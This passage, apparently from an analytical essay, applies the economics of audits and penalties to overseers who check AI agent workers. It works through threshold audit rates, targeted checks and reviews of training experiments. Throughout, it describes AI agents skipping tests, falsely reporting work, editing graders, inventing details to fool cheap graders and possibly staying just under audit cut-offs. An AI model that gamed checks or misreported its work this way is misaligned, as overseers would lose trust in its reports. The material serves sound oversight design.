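Rauhut and Junker tested Tsebelis's prediction on 196 people at the University of Leipzig. They first had the participants earn money in a quiz. Then, in each of 30 rounds, a computer put the participants into groups of two potential thieves and two inspectors. A thief gained 5 points by stealing from the other potential thief, who lost 10. Each inspector could spend 5 points to inspect one of the potential thieves, and earned 10 for catching a theft. A caught thief lost 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the low punishment and others with the high one.

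Both theft and inspection fell when the punishment rose. In equilibrium, people would have stolen half the time under both punishments, and inspections would have fallen from 83% to 20%. Inspectors cut back less than that. *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) reports the same pattern, apparently from the same experiment, and finds that people in these games learn slowly.

Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people are not fully rational. Their inspectors kept checking when a perfect strategist would have stopped, which gave them some of the benefit of committing to checks without having promised any. The same tendency should help human overseers, but it is less clear that it would help an overseer that leaves the decision to software built to cut spending as soon as checks cost more than they save.

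*Encouraging compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) starts from the standard prediction that fines for violators reduce violations while bonuses for people found complying increase them. In its experiment, fines did reduce violations. The prediction can differ from Tsebelis's because of who pays the bonuses and who collects the fines. Suppose the overseer in the example paid a $5 bonus for every checked task that raised no flag. Checking honest work would become more expensive, so violations would have to reach about 9% before checks paid for themselves. If the overseer instead collected a $40 fine for every flag, the figure would drop to about 5%. With AI agents, the overseer usually collects nothing, because a lower training reward for the worker isn't income for anyone else, so Tsebelis's version fits better.

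When the same employer and worker meet repeatedly, the distinction matters less. In another experiment, Nosenzo and colleagues let employers reward or punish workers only after an inspection, and both reduced shirking equally well. When employers could also reward or punish without inspecting, rewards worked better than punishments.

These experiments don't show whether people infer the audit rate from the penalty. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) asked participants directly. The 675 participants played in groups of three, in which one person could take money meant for the Red Cross. That person saw the penalty but not the probability of detection. Another player had chosen that probability from five levels between 25% and 85% and helped pay for it.

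When a player had chosen the penalty deliberately, higher penalties came with more detection. Tsebelis predicted the opposite, though the enforcers earned nothing by catching anyone, so their motives differed from those in the standard game. The potential takers didn't notice the connection. About a third expected more detection with a higher penalty, another third expected less, and the rest expected no difference or showed no clear pattern. Their guesses about the probability of detection were off by more than 33 percentage points on average.

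People took the money less often when the penalty was higher, so the penalty itself still deterred them. But an overseer who chooses a high audit rate should announce it, because workers may not guess it otherwise.

### When the gain is unknown or varies

The hardest number to find is *g*. The overseer sets the penalty and can measure *d* and *f* with planted faults, but *g*, the temptation, depends on the agent and the task. A worker with an hour of tedious tests to run gains more from skipping them than one with a single quick test.

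When *g* varies, raising the audit rate deters violations gradually instead of all at once at a single threshold. Friehe and colleagues model potential offenders who all face the same penalty but differ in how much taking the money would trouble them, so each increase in expected punishment deters a few more. The same holds for workers. At a penalty of 20, an audit rate *p* deters every violation whose gain is below 15.6 × *p*, so the example's full budget, a rate of 10%, deters violations with gains below 1.56.

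Setting the audit rate for the average gain is a mistake. Suppose gains are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. A rate of 6.4%, set for the average gain of 1, leaves half of the tasks with a violation and costs about $95 per task. A rate of 9.6% deters every violation and costs $0.96 per task. An overseer who is unsure should err on the high side, because checking too much wastes a few cents per task, while checking too little can lose most of $200.

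Raising the audit rate by one percentage point costs $0.10 per task. At a rate near 10%, deterring a violation saves about $184, which is less than the full loss because the checks would have caught some violations anyway. The increase pays for itself if it deters a violation in about one task in 1,800.

That rule also shows when to stop raising the audit rate. Suppose 1% of tasks offer a gain of 5, and the rest are spread between 0.5 and 1.5 as before. Deterring every violation would take a rate of 32% and cost $3.21 per task. Staying at 9.6% and accepting violations in the tempting 1% costs about $2.81. Recognising those tasks in advance and checking them more often would be cheaper still.

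The overseer can estimate *g* by trying different audit rates. With a penalty of 20, if violations are common at a 4% audit rate but almost vanish at 7%, most gains lie between about 0.6 and 1.1. The safest place to try low rates is a test environment where violations do no damage, though an agent that recognises the test may behave differently. On real work, the overseer can start with a high rate and lower it for one small group at a time. Agents need enough time to react to each rate before the overseer compares the results.

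### Training the worker and the checker together

Agarwal and colleagues assume that nobody can observe the gain and that it changes during training. In their model, the gain is an extra pull toward bad answers, and this pull can vary by prompt. For example, earlier training may have taught a model to give a plausible wrong answer instead of "I don't know."

They call the worker a *solver* and the checker an *auditor*, and both learn from rewards. If audits are always right, the solver is indifferent when the audit rate equals its gain divided by its penalty, as in the formula above with *d* = 1 and *f* = 0. The auditor earns a reward for a catch, pays a cost for each audit and loses points for a false alarm. It is indifferent when the share of good answers is

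(catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm cost)

If a catch is worth $160, an audit costs $10 and false alarms cost nothing, this gives 93.75% good answers, or the same 6.25% violation rate as in the example.

In theory, a developer can place this equilibrium anywhere by choosing the rewards, but gradual training may not settle there. The best outcome for the developer is a solver that always behaves well and an auditor that hardly ever needs to audit. No fixed rewards make this outcome an equilibrium if the solver can gain from misbehaving, because it has a reason to misbehave once audits stop. Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. Since both models adapt gradually, a controller can adjust the rewards before either has drifted far.

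The experiment used two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, one as the solver and one as the auditor. The solver wrote a Python program or declined to answer. The auditor read the program and either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or raised no objection. Known tests then determined whether the program was correct. In each of 80 training rounds, a controller picked one of eight sets of rewards. It favoured sets that had scored well on separate problems but kept trying the others. A correct program that the auditor left alone scored 1 for the developer, a caught error 0.5, declining to answer 0.1, a false alarm −0.3 and an undetected error −1.

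On held-out problems, the share of all attempts that ended in a wrong program (what the researchers call the hallucination rate) fell from 0.619 to 0.286. Three comparison runs barely improved:

| Training method | Final hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Rewards that changed during training | 0.286 |
| Fixed rewards, the controller's default set | 0.598 |
| Fixed rewards for correct or incorrect answers | 0.608 |
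| Solver trained alone | 0.622 |

Most of the improvement seems to come from declining to answer. When the researchers forced the final solver to attempt every problem, 58% of its programs failed, close to its initial failure rate. It did choose well when to decline, since it failed 86% of the problems it would have skipped. An overseer worried about false reports is better off with a worker that admits it can't do a task, but the task still isn't done.

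By round 46 of the run with the default rewards, the auditor was declining to object 99.7% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to the solver becoming more competent, which left too little reward for auditing. That can't be the whole explanation, because about 60% of the attempts on held-out problems still ended in wrong programs when training finished. The default rewards also took 2 points from the auditor for an unusable test and gave it only 1 for a catch, which may have made it safer not to object.

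The results were weaker on new material. On 400 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming-contest tasks, the solver's hallucination rate was 0.5675, compared with 0.8400 for the model trained with fixed correct-or-incorrect rewards. But the solver declined so often that it solved fewer problems than the fixed-reward model, and its total score for the developer was lower than the original, untrained model's. The controller had tuned the balance between answering and declining to the training problems, which were easier.

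Each method also had only one training run. The published error ranges cover the choice of test problems but not the variation between training runs, so a second run might give a noticeably different result. Still, the gap between 0.286 and about 0.6 is large enough that some real effect is likely. The experiment doesn't test the threshold formula, because the auditor checked every program the solver submitted, and a wrong program may be an honest mistake.

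In a side experiment, changing the rewards 40 times gave better results than changing them 80 or 160 times over about the same total amount of training. The likely reason is that the models need time to respond before anyone can tell whether a set of rewards works. The same probably applies to an audit rate, which suggests leaving time between changes to see their effect.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a safeguard that works like a commitment. A more expensive judge reviews every answer the auditor flags, plus a random share of the answers it passes. The system draws this share after both models have acted, so neither can predict which answers the judge will see. An auditor that flags nothing then can't hide the solver's errors completely, but the random share becomes the only deterrent, so it has to be at least as large as the threshold. In the example, that is 6.4% at a penalty of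 20, if the judge is as accurate as the example's checker.

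## Choosing between more checks and larger penalties

An overseer who commits to an audit rate can halve the number of checks by doubling the penalty. Since a larger penalty may require no extra resources, the most efficient plan seems to be a very large penalty and very few checks.

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment* (a reprint of the 1968 paper), reaches that conclusion for *risk-neutral* offenders, who care only about the average outcome. If the fine rises in the same proportion as the chance of conviction falls, they commit as many offences as before, and the state spends less on police and courts. The best policy is then a very high fine and a chance of conviction close to zero. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, add that a fine can't exceed the offender's wealth, so the best fine in this simple case equals that wealth.

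### The trade-off in the example

The table gives the threshold audit rate for three penalties, with the same checker and the same gain of 1 as before.

| Penalty (*S*) | Audit rate needed | Cost of checks per day | Honest worker's expected loss per task | Variance of that loss | One false alarm per worker every |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.8% | $1,282 | 0.026 | 0.26 | 39 days |
| 20 | 6.4% | $641 | 0.026 | 0.51 | 78 days |
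| 50 | 2.6% | $256 | 0.026 | 1.28 | 195 days |

At the threshold, an honest worker's expected loss from false alarms, *p* × *f* × *S*, equals *g* × *f* / (*d* − *f*), which doesn't depend on *S*. So on average, honest workers are no worse off under rare checks with heavy penalties than under frequent checks with light ones.

The variance of the loss, which measures how widely it swings around its average, grows in proportion to *S*. At a penalty of 10, an honest worker loses one day's reward about every 39 days. At 50, it loses five days' reward at once, about once every six and a half months. Becker's argument, taken further, leads to a penalty of 1,000, which would need only 1.3 checks a day for the whole hierarchy, at a cost of $13. About once every 39 days, one of the 100 workers would then lose 100 days' reward despite working honestly.

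An overseer who checks rarely also learns very little. After a day of 128 clean checks, the violation rate could still be as high as 2.9%, by the rule of three. After 26, it could be 14%. An overseer who relies on a heavy penalty instead of frequent checks therefore takes longer to find out that the penalty isn't working.

### Risk, mistakes and worse violations

Most people dislike risk, which weakens the case for the largest possible fine. Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, first proved that the best fine may be below the maximum when people are risk averse. A very large fine that is rarely imposed creates a risk that people would pay to avoid, and their model counts this as a cost to society. If people are risk averse enough, this cost exceeds the savings on enforcement.

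Polinsky and Shavell's later survey adds a qualification. If the law punishes only people who break a clear standard, and is enforced without mistakes, then everyone who complies is safe and the maximum fine is best again. Mistakes put people who comply at risk again. The overseer's rule does set a clear standard, because it forbids certain acts, but 2% of checks on honest work raise a false alarm.

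An AI worker may not be averse to risk in the way people are. Training methods generally push a model toward a higher average reward, regardless of how much the reward varies. In theory, then, Becker's argument should fit a model in training better than it fits a person. Variance still matters in training, but for a different reason, which an experiment described below shows.

A very heavy penalty for an ordinary violation also leaves no room to punish a worse one more heavily. *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler 1974, first published in 1970) gives the example of a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars and may as well take $5,000. If minor assault and murder both carry the death penalty, an attacker faces no added penalty for murder. Economists call the deterrent effect of an added penalty *marginal deterrence*.

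Suppose the overseer checks 10% of tasks and the penalty is 20 for any violation. On one unusually tedious task, a worker gains 2 by reporting a test it never ran. The expected penalty is 1.6, so the worker still benefits from the violation. Editing the grader so that everything passes would gain the worker 2.1 and do far more damage. Because the penalty is the same for both, the worker does slightly better by editing the grader.

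To prevent this, the difference between the two penalties has to be larger than the difference in gains divided by *p* × *d*. Here that is 0.1 / 0.08 = 1.25, so any penalty above 21.25 for editing the grader is enough. At an audit rate of 2.6%, the difference would have to be about 4.9. When checks are rarer, then, both the lowest penalty and the gap between penalties have to be larger. The overseer could instead check more often wherever the worse violation is possible. Stigler similarly expects the state to pursue serious offenders more persistently as well as punish them more.

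### What a penalty can be for an AI agent

Economists can assume that a fine hurts the person who pays it, but the overseer of an AI agent has to ask what the agent can lose and whether the loss will change its later behavior.

The simplest penalty is lost credit. The overseer throws out the work and cancels the reward for it, and perhaps for other recent tasks. This has the same limit as a fine, because a worker can't lose more than it has. A short-lived subagent that does five tasks can lose at most 5, which raises the threshold to 25.6%. One that does a single task can lose only 1, which raises the threshold to 128%, so even checking every task wouldn't deter it.

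A negative training reward has no such limit, because the developer chooses its size and it acts on the model, which outlasts any one worker. But only someone who can train the model can use this penalty. An overseer who rents a model from another company usually can't train it, and recording a penalty only in the overseer's own log doesn't change the model.

The overseer can also take away permissions, such as the right to edit tests or to merge code without approval. This can work even on an agent that cares about nothing, because a worker that can't edit the tests can't tamper with them. Criminologists call the equivalent effect of prison *incapacitation* and distinguish it from deterrence. Replacing the worker works the same way if the new one is better.

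These penalties also differ in how much they burden the overseer. Becker points out that a fine costs society roughly nothing, since someone else receives the money, whereas prison harms the prisoner and costs taxpayers money. Lowering a training reward, like a fine, burdens the overseer little. Removing permissions is more like prison because it makes the worker less useful, and the overseer bears that loss after every false alarm too.

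Several things can make a penalty ineffective without anyone noticing:

- The worker shuts down before the check is finished, and nothing carries over to the next one.
- The worker ignores a penalty announced in its instructions, a possibility that a later section takes up.
- The training code limits rewards to a fixed range to keep training stable. If the lower limit is −10, a penalty of 50 acts like a penalty of 10, and the 2.6% audit rate that goes with 50 is far too low.
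- Every attempt at a task contains the same violation and gets the same penalty. Many training methods score each attempt against other attempts at the same task, so if all of them lose equally, the model has nothing better to learn from.

Even a penalty that does change behaviour may teach an agent to hide violations instead of giving them up.

### Testing the trade-off in training

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Becker's prediction on a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, during training. The model learned to write answers that scored well with a cheap automatic grader that was easy to fool. For example, the grader couldn't verify facts and rewarded confident details, so the model learned to invent such details. When researchers asked about studies, laws and towns that don't exist, it made something up 97% of the time.

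The checks used two larger grading models, whose average score stood for true quality. The researchers call the gap between the cheap score and the true score *rent*, an economist's word for income that nothing of value backs. An unchecked answer earned the cheap score. A checked answer earned

true score − *F* × (rent above a tolerance)

where *F* is the fine and the tolerance is a level of rent that 90% of the original model's answers stayed below. The design keeps the audit rate times the fine equal to 1, so that if Becker is right and the model is risk neutral, all the combinations should work equally well. Each ran for 600 training steps, three times over.

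Two AI judges compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 300 prompts. The win rate is the share of comparisons the trained model won. The last column gives the share of the cheap score's improvement that was rent.

| Condition | Audit rate | Fine | Win rate | Rent share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | none | 0.666 | 0.41 |
| Rare and severe | 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 |
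| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 |
| Frequent and mild | 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 |
| True score, no fine | 5% | none | 0.680 | 0.37 |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 0.731 | 0.05 |

Frequent, mild audits did better. Wang and colleagues estimate that the win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.065). Audits at a 2% rate barely improved on no audits, although they halved the rent share.

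Nearly all of the rise came between 2% and 5%, and going from 5% to 20% added only 0.005 for four times as many audits. The location of the jump is uncertain, because there were only three runs at each rate and the 5% runs varied the most. The true score, by contrast, was about the same at 2% and 5% and clearly higher at 20%. The researchers preferred the judges' verdict because audits feed the true score into training, which makes it a biased measure of the result. The evidence that 20% beats 2% is fairly good, but there is little evidence on whether an overseer needs 5% or 15%.

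#### Why rare fines taught so little

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise. At each step the model wrote eight answers to each of 64 prompts, and the training method compared each answer's reward with the average of the other seven. When one answer receives a very large fine, the update pushes the model strongly away from everything in that answer and toward the other seven, even if they contain the same trick but were not audited. These errors cancel out over many steps, but a few fined answers dominate each individual update. The most extreme adjustment was −28.7 with 2% audits, −7.5 with 20% audits and −1.3 with none.

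The same problem would arise in the running example if the overseer trained its workers under these checks. If a training batch contains 20 violations, then at a penalty of 50 and an audit rate of 2.6%, there is a 66% chance that none of them is penalized, in which case the update makes violations more likely. At a penalty of 10 and an audit rate of 12.8%, that chance is 11%.

Larger batches would average out some of the noise, but they don't restore Becker's saving. With the expected fine held constant, the variance of the fines grows roughly in proportion to their size, so a fine of 50 needs a batch about ten times as large as a fine of 5 to be equally noisy. Auditing 2% of a batch ten times as large takes as many audits as auditing 20% of the original, so rare audits save money only if the developer wanted the larger batch anyway.

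The improvement might also come from the audits themselves. With more audits, more answers earn the true score instead of the approximate one, which improves training with or without a fine. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues ran 5% audits without fines. The win rate rose by 0.014, about a third of the gain with fines, so the fine seems to account for most of the gain at that rate. They didn't run the same test at 20%, where the true score would matter more.

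#### Random and targeted audits

The targeted audits checked an answer whenever the cheap grader's score was much higher than that of a second cheap grader built on a different model. The researchers set the cut-off to select 5% of the original model's answers. As the model changed during training, the graders' scores differed more often and the rule selected 8.2%. The targeted runs had the highest win rate of any partial audit, but also used more audits than the 5% runs. Random audits raised the win rate by 0.0028 per thousand audits and targeted audits by 0.0026, which is practically the same.

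A model may learn to stay just under a fixed audit cut-off. Taxpayers are known to report incomes just below a threshold where the tax rate changes, and economists measure this *bunching* by counting how many more people than expected fall just under the threshold. Wang and colleagues applied the same test and found 3.7% more answers than expected just below the cut-off under targeted audits, and 0.1% more under random audits, which have no cut-off to avoid. The confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.2% to 7.6%, which includes zero, so this is only weak evidence that models learn to stay under the cut-off. Any avoidance was small, because the share of answers above the cut-off rose during training.

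#### What an overseer can take from it

This was a small experiment on a model with under 2 billion parameters, and the audits ran on only one combination of model and grader. The task was answering single prompts, which is very different from months of work by a team of agents. The audits used the same measure that defined true quality, so they could not raise false alarms. Nobody told the model about the audits, so the results apply to penalties in training and don't show the effect of announced penalties.

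Even so, the result should make an overseer reluctant to save money on checks by raising the penalty. In the example, raising the penalty from 20 to 50 saves $385 a day at the threshold. If the rarer checks failed to deter workers and they all took the shortcut, the loss would be about $196,000 a day. If the penalty of 20 works, the saving is worth it only when the chance of failure is below about one in 500, and nobody knows enough about AI agents to be that confident.

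A more sensible plan is to raise the penalty only until the budget covers the threshold with some margin. At a penalty of 20, all 100 checks give a rate of 10%, which is 56% above the threshold. Raising the penalty to 50 with the same checks would widen the margin, but an honest worker's expected loss from false alarms would rise from 0.04 to 0.10 per task, and the penalties in training would be noisier.

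### Certainty and severity in people

Criminologists have long argued that the certainty of punishment deters people more than its severity. Nagin's *Deterrence*, which draws on his 2013 review of the evidence, narrows this to the certainty of being caught. Lengthening a sentence that is already long seems to add little deterrence. In Richmond, Virginia, much longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect on gun homicides. In Florida, offending hardly fell when young people turned 18 and faced adult courts. California's "three strikes" law, which carried a sentence of 25 years or more for a third serious offence, reduced arrests among people with two strikes by about 20%, but the extra years in prison probably cost far more than the crimes they prevented.

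The penalty still has to be unpleasant. In one randomised trial, people who owed court fines were much more likely to pay when they faced a short, imminent jail term. Nagin takes this to mean that a penalty needn't be draconian if it is unpleasant and nearly certain.

Laboratory experiments can hold the expected fine constant, which crime statistics can't, and some find instead that severity deters more than certainty. In *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment* (Friesen, 2009; journal version 2012), 139 Australian students decided in each of 30 rounds whether to pay the cost of obeying a regulation or risk a fine. When the chance of inspection rose by one percentage point and the fine fell enough to keep the expected fine the same, students became almost one percentage point less likely to comply.

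Becker's theory predicts this stronger response to larger fines for people who dislike risk, as 83% of the students did, judging by their choices between lotteries. The theory also implies that if certainty deters criminals more than severity does, they must enjoy risk. In an earlier experiment that Friesen describes, students responded more to larger fines and prisoners responded more to a higher chance of detection. But the two groups' risk attitudes did not differ when measured by hypothetical choices in that experiment, so risk attitudes are a plausible but unproven explanation.

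Friesen's result is also less relevant to the overseer than it appears. It holds for rounds in which obeying cost more than the expected fine, so a risk-neutral person would always violate. When an overseer sets the audit rate above the threshold, the expected penalty is larger than the gain from violating. In rounds where this was true, the results were mixed, and four of the six comparisons showed no change in compliance.

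*Economic Experiments to Compare the Effectiveness of Punishment Severity*, by Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee, seems to favor more frequent checks over larger penalties. Students in Thailand marked their own ten-question quiz and earned 30 baht, a little under a dollar, for each correct answer they reported. Larger penalties made no difference when the chance of a check was 1%. When the only penalty was losing the payment, reported scores fell to about the level of fully checked quizzes once the chance of a check reached 50%.

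The threshold formula predicts both results without giving certainty a special role. A student could lose at most 600 baht to the heaviest penalty, so a 1% chance of it meant an expected loss of at most 6 baht, much less than the 30 baht gained by claiming one extra answer. The experiment shows that when a penalty has a ceiling, making it large can't make up for checks that are too rare. The penalty for a subagent that exists for one afternoon also has a ceiling.

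The human evidence on crime and the training experiment both favour frequent checks, but for different reasons, so neither should count as confirming the other. Nagin suggests that the certainty of being caught matters to people partly because those who are arrested lose standing and the respect of friends and family, even when the sentence is light. A model in training has no such losses, but it has difficulty learning from a penalty that follows only one in 50 violations.

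### Rewarding honest work

The worker can also earn a bonus when a check finds nothing wrong. Since *S* measures the gap between a flag and a clean check, a penalty of 10 combined with a bonus of 10 needs no more checks than a penalty of 20.

Bonuses get around the limit on what a worker can lose. A subagent that does a single task can lose only the 1 it earns, but a bonus of 19 for a clean check would raise *S* to 20. If the bonus uses real resources, such as money or computing time, it takes a lot of them, because an honest worker checked at a rate of 6.4% would collect about 1.2 in bonuses per task, more than it earns for the work.

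*Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating* (Henderson, 2025) reports an online experiment that tested bonuses on people. A small chance of a large reward for honesty reduced cheating when the audits also carried punishments. Small rewards had no effect on cheating or increased it. For people, at least, this gives an overseer little reason to replace penalties with small rewards.

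In training, a bonus costs no money but can add a lot of noise to the rewards. An honest worker receives a penalty only after a false alarm but receives a bonus after nearly every check, so two equally honest pieces of work can earn very different rewards because only one was checked. With a bonus of 20 and no penalty, the variance of an honest worker's reward would be about 24 per task, compared with 0.51 for a penalty of 20. The developer can remove most of this noise by comparing checked work only with other checked work. This is fair if the checks are random, because being checked then does not depend on the worker's behavior.

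## Dividing checks among subagents on the same level

When the overseer can tell in advance which tasks are more tempting, it can give each kind its own audit rate.

### A separate rate for each class of task

Suppose the example's 1,000 daily tasks fall into three classes and the penalty is 20. The overseer can work out a threshold for each class.

| Class | Tasks | Gain (*g*) | Threshold | Checks per day |
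|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 0.25 | 1.6% | 11 |
| Ordinary | 200 | 1 | 6.4% | 13 |
| Tedious | 100 | 4 | 25.6% | 26 |

About 50 checks a day, half the budget, deter shortcuts in all three classes. A uniform rate would have to be 25.6%, or 256 checks a day, to do the same. Spreading 50 checks evenly gives a rate of 5%, which deters shortcuts only in the routine tasks. Workers would take shortcuts in the other 300 tasks, at a cost of nearly $58,000 a day.

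The threshold doesn't depend on how much a violation harms the overseer, because a worker compares only its own gain and penalty. Harm matters when the budget can't cover every class. One check, used at the threshold rate, deters violations in about 62 routine tasks, 16 ordinary ones or 4 tedious ones. If every violation costs $200, the overseer should cover the routine tasks first, even though they are the least tempting. If a violation in a tedious task cost $4,000, a check there would prevent about $15,600 of damage, compared with $12,500 for a check on routine work, so the tedious tasks should come first.

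The overseer can also sort tasks by the model that does them, since cheating rates differ so much between models. But the worker shouldn't be able to choose a task's class, because labeling a tedious task as routine cuts the audit rate from 25.6% to 1.6%.

### When the budget covers only part of the work

Now go back to a gain of 1 on every task, with a penalty of 10. The threshold is 12.8%, so 100 checks spread over 1,000 tasks deter nobody, and the overseer loses about $185,000 a day. If the overseer instead announces a rate of 12.8% for 780 of the tasks and no checks on the rest, the 780 are honest. The other 220 all contain violations, and the loss falls to about $45,000. (In practice the rate should be a little higher and the group a little smaller, to leave a margin.)

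Lazear (2004) makes this argument about traffic police in *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*. If there are so few officers that drivers would speed everywhere when the officers' positions are secret, announcing the positions at least stops speeding on those roads. If there are enough officers to deter everyone, it is better to keep their positions secret. In the example, naming the exact 100 tasks to be checked would deter only 100 violations, even though a 12.8% chance of a check is enough to deter a worker.

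Lazear also points out that a tax authority with few auditors deters more fraud by announcing what it will audit, but collects more money by keeping that secret, because everyone then cheats and some pay fines. In the example, evenly spread checks catch 80 violations a day and concentrated checks catch none.

Concentrating checks on some subagents isn't always better than spreading them evenly, but it can be. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) gives an example with 100 citizens. Half never commit crimes, and the other half do unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, all 50 potential criminals offend. Suppose instead that they announce they will check all 50 brown-eyed people and nobody else. If eye colour is unrelated to crime, only the 25 blue-eyed potential criminals offend.

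Whether this works depends on how the gains from violations are distributed. At a penalty of 10, a 10% audit rate deters violations with gains below 0.78, and a 20% rate deters those with gains below 1.56. The table shows how many of the 1,000 tasks are done honestly under each way of using 100 checks.

| Gains | 10% on all tasks | 20% on half of them |
|---|---|---|
| All equal to 1 | 0 | 500 |
| Spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 | 280 | 500 |
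| Spread evenly from 0 to 1.5 | 520 | 500 |
| Mostly small, a few very large (exponential, average 1) | 542 | 395 |

Concentrating checks on some subagents helps when a low rate deters almost nobody and a higher one deters many. When small gains are the most common and larger ones become steadily rarer, the first few checks do the most good, so spreading them works better. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two groups with different rates, as long as they can't tell in advance who is more tempted. When that is known, as with the three classes above, each class needs its own calculation.

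The result also depends on two conditions that an overseer of AI agents has to verify. People must know which group they are in, and they must not be able to move to the other one. A worker that can't tell whether its task is in the checked group faces an average check rate of 10%, and the advantage disappears. Likewise, a model that sees no difference between the groups in training learns from the average penalty, while one that does may learn to take shortcuts wherever there are no checks.

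Eeckhout and colleagues apply their theory to radar speed checks in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders from 2000 to 2003. The police announced some checks in advance, giving the section of highway and a six-hour period, and the rotation of these checks didn't seem to depend on where people were likely to speed. The researchers compared speeding with and without an announcement, and estimated that the benefit of slightly more enforcement was close to its cost. This is good evidence that the police used something like the theory's strategy, but weaker evidence that spreading the checks would have worked worse.

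Rotation also has a limit, because the effect of a crackdown can fade quickly. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, describes a programme in which speeds began to rise within a week of the last enforcement on a road. After a month, the enforcement had no detectable effect.

The main objection to concentrating checks is the harm done by the unchecked group. In the example, that harm costs $44,000 a day, and violations may spread to other agents. In Vaid's experiments, agents that saw a teammate's cheating accepted usually cheated too. It would be safer to leave whole teams with separate records unchecked than to leave out a few workers in every team. It would also be safer to give the unchecked teams the work where violations do the least harm.

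Paying for more checks would be better still. Another 28 a day would cover every subagent for about $280. Splitting the work into a checked and an unchecked group makes sense only if the number of checks can't be increased, for example because the only people qualified to do them have no more hours available.

Having two groups makes it easy to estimate what another check is worth. When the budget grows, the best plan keeps both audit rates the same and moves some tasks into the checked group. Each extra check therefore reduces violations by the difference between the groups' violation rates divided by the difference between their audit rates. In the example, this is 1 / 0.128, or 7.8 violations, worth $1,560. To use the formula, the overseer has to check at least a few tasks in the unchecked group to estimate its violation rate.

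### Security games and audit games

The threshold rule assumes that a worker decides separately about each task. An agent might instead be looking for one good opportunity to do something forbidden, and which task it chooses is then very important to the overseer. *Security games* model this case. A defender announces how likely it is to guard each target, and an attacker who knows the probabilities picks the target that suits it best. These are called *Stackelberg* games because the defender commits first. *Computing Optimal Randomized Resource Allocations for Massive Security Games* (Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues, 2009) mentions that Los Angeles International Airport has used such a system to randomise its security.

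Suppose a worker will commit at most one violation, in one of two tasks, for which the penalty is 20. Changing a live payment system would gain it 4 and cost the overseer $4,000, while skipping a test would gain it 1 and cost the overseer $200. The overseer's audit rates for the two tasks can add up to at most 25%, but deterring both violations would require a total of 32%.

If each task has a 12.5% chance of being checked, the worker expects to lose by skipping the test but to gain 2.05 by changing the payment system. It changes the payment system, and the overseer loses an average of $3,600 after allowing for catches. If the chance is 22.5% for the payment system and 2.5% for the test, the worker expects to gain 0.49 by changing the payment system and 0.61 by skipping the test. It skips the test, and the overseer's average loss is $196. The second split still doesn't prevent a violation,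 but it makes the less harmful one more attractive to the worker.

Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, add a penalty that the defender can choose. Their main example is a hospital that audits employees' access to patient records. A harsher penalty deters more but has a cost of its own, such as a fearful workplace. The algorithm finds the audit rates and the penalty together:

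1. Choose one target and suppose that it is the adversary's best choice.
2. Look for the audit rates and penalty that are best for the defender while keeping this supposition true. If the penalty is already fixed, this is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that software solves quickly.
3. If the penalty can vary, it multiplies the audit rates and the problem is no longer linear. But in the best solution, every other target either gets no audits or gets just enough to make it exactly as attractive as the chosen one. Sort the other targets by how attractive they are without audits, and try each place where the line between audited and unaudited targets could fall.
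4. For each position of the line, everything now depends on the penalty alone. Find its best value with calculus, to whatever precision is needed.
5. Repeat for every target, and keep the solution that is best for the defender.

The calculation in the example above follows steps 1, 2 and 5. If the payment system is the worker's best choice, the overseer can't reduce its loss below about $3,300. If the test is the worker's best choice, the loss is below $200, so the overseer sets checking rates that make the test more attractive to the worker than the payment system. The same method can also show whether full deterrence is worthwhile if we add an imaginary target, with no gain and no harm, to represent committing no violation.

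An overseer who has already set a penalty can skip steps 3 and 4. Without a fixed penalty, the computing time for each chosen target can grow with the fifth power of the number of targets. This is manageable for three classes but not for 1,000 separate tasks, so grouping tasks into classes saves computation as well as effort.

The original model lets the defender audit only one target at a time. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows several auditors, each of whom can audit only certain targets, as when managers audit only their direct reports.

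### Agents that choose their reports together

Security games have one attacker, but a hierarchy has many workers, who may all respond to the audit rates in the same way. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study this problem for benefit claims, such as those made to a US programme that pays only people with less than $2,000 in countable assets. In their model, each person knows their own situation, makes a claim and receives the payment for that claim. The agency announces an audit rate for each kind of claim and penalises false ones. If several patterns of claims are equilibria, the people together choose the one worst for the agency.

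This pessimism is more justified for AI agents than for benefit claimants, because a hundred copies of one model may well make the same choice without communicating, whereas claimants would have to organise.

Suppose that checks are perfect, as the model assumes, and that workers earn 1 for reporting a task as partly done, 2 for finished but untested, and 3 for finished and tested. A caught false report carries a penalty of 20. The overseer's priority is preventing false claims of tested work, so it checks slightly more than 10% of the reports that claim it and no others. A worker with a partly done task now expects less from claiming that it is tested than the 1 it would earn for telling the truth. But claiming that the task is finished and untested still earns 2 without risk, so every worker with a partly done task does that. To prevent this, the overseer also has to check slightly more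 than 5% of the reports of finished but untested work. Das and colleagues illustrate the same effect in their slides, where auditing only the highest claim moves all the false claims to the next one down.

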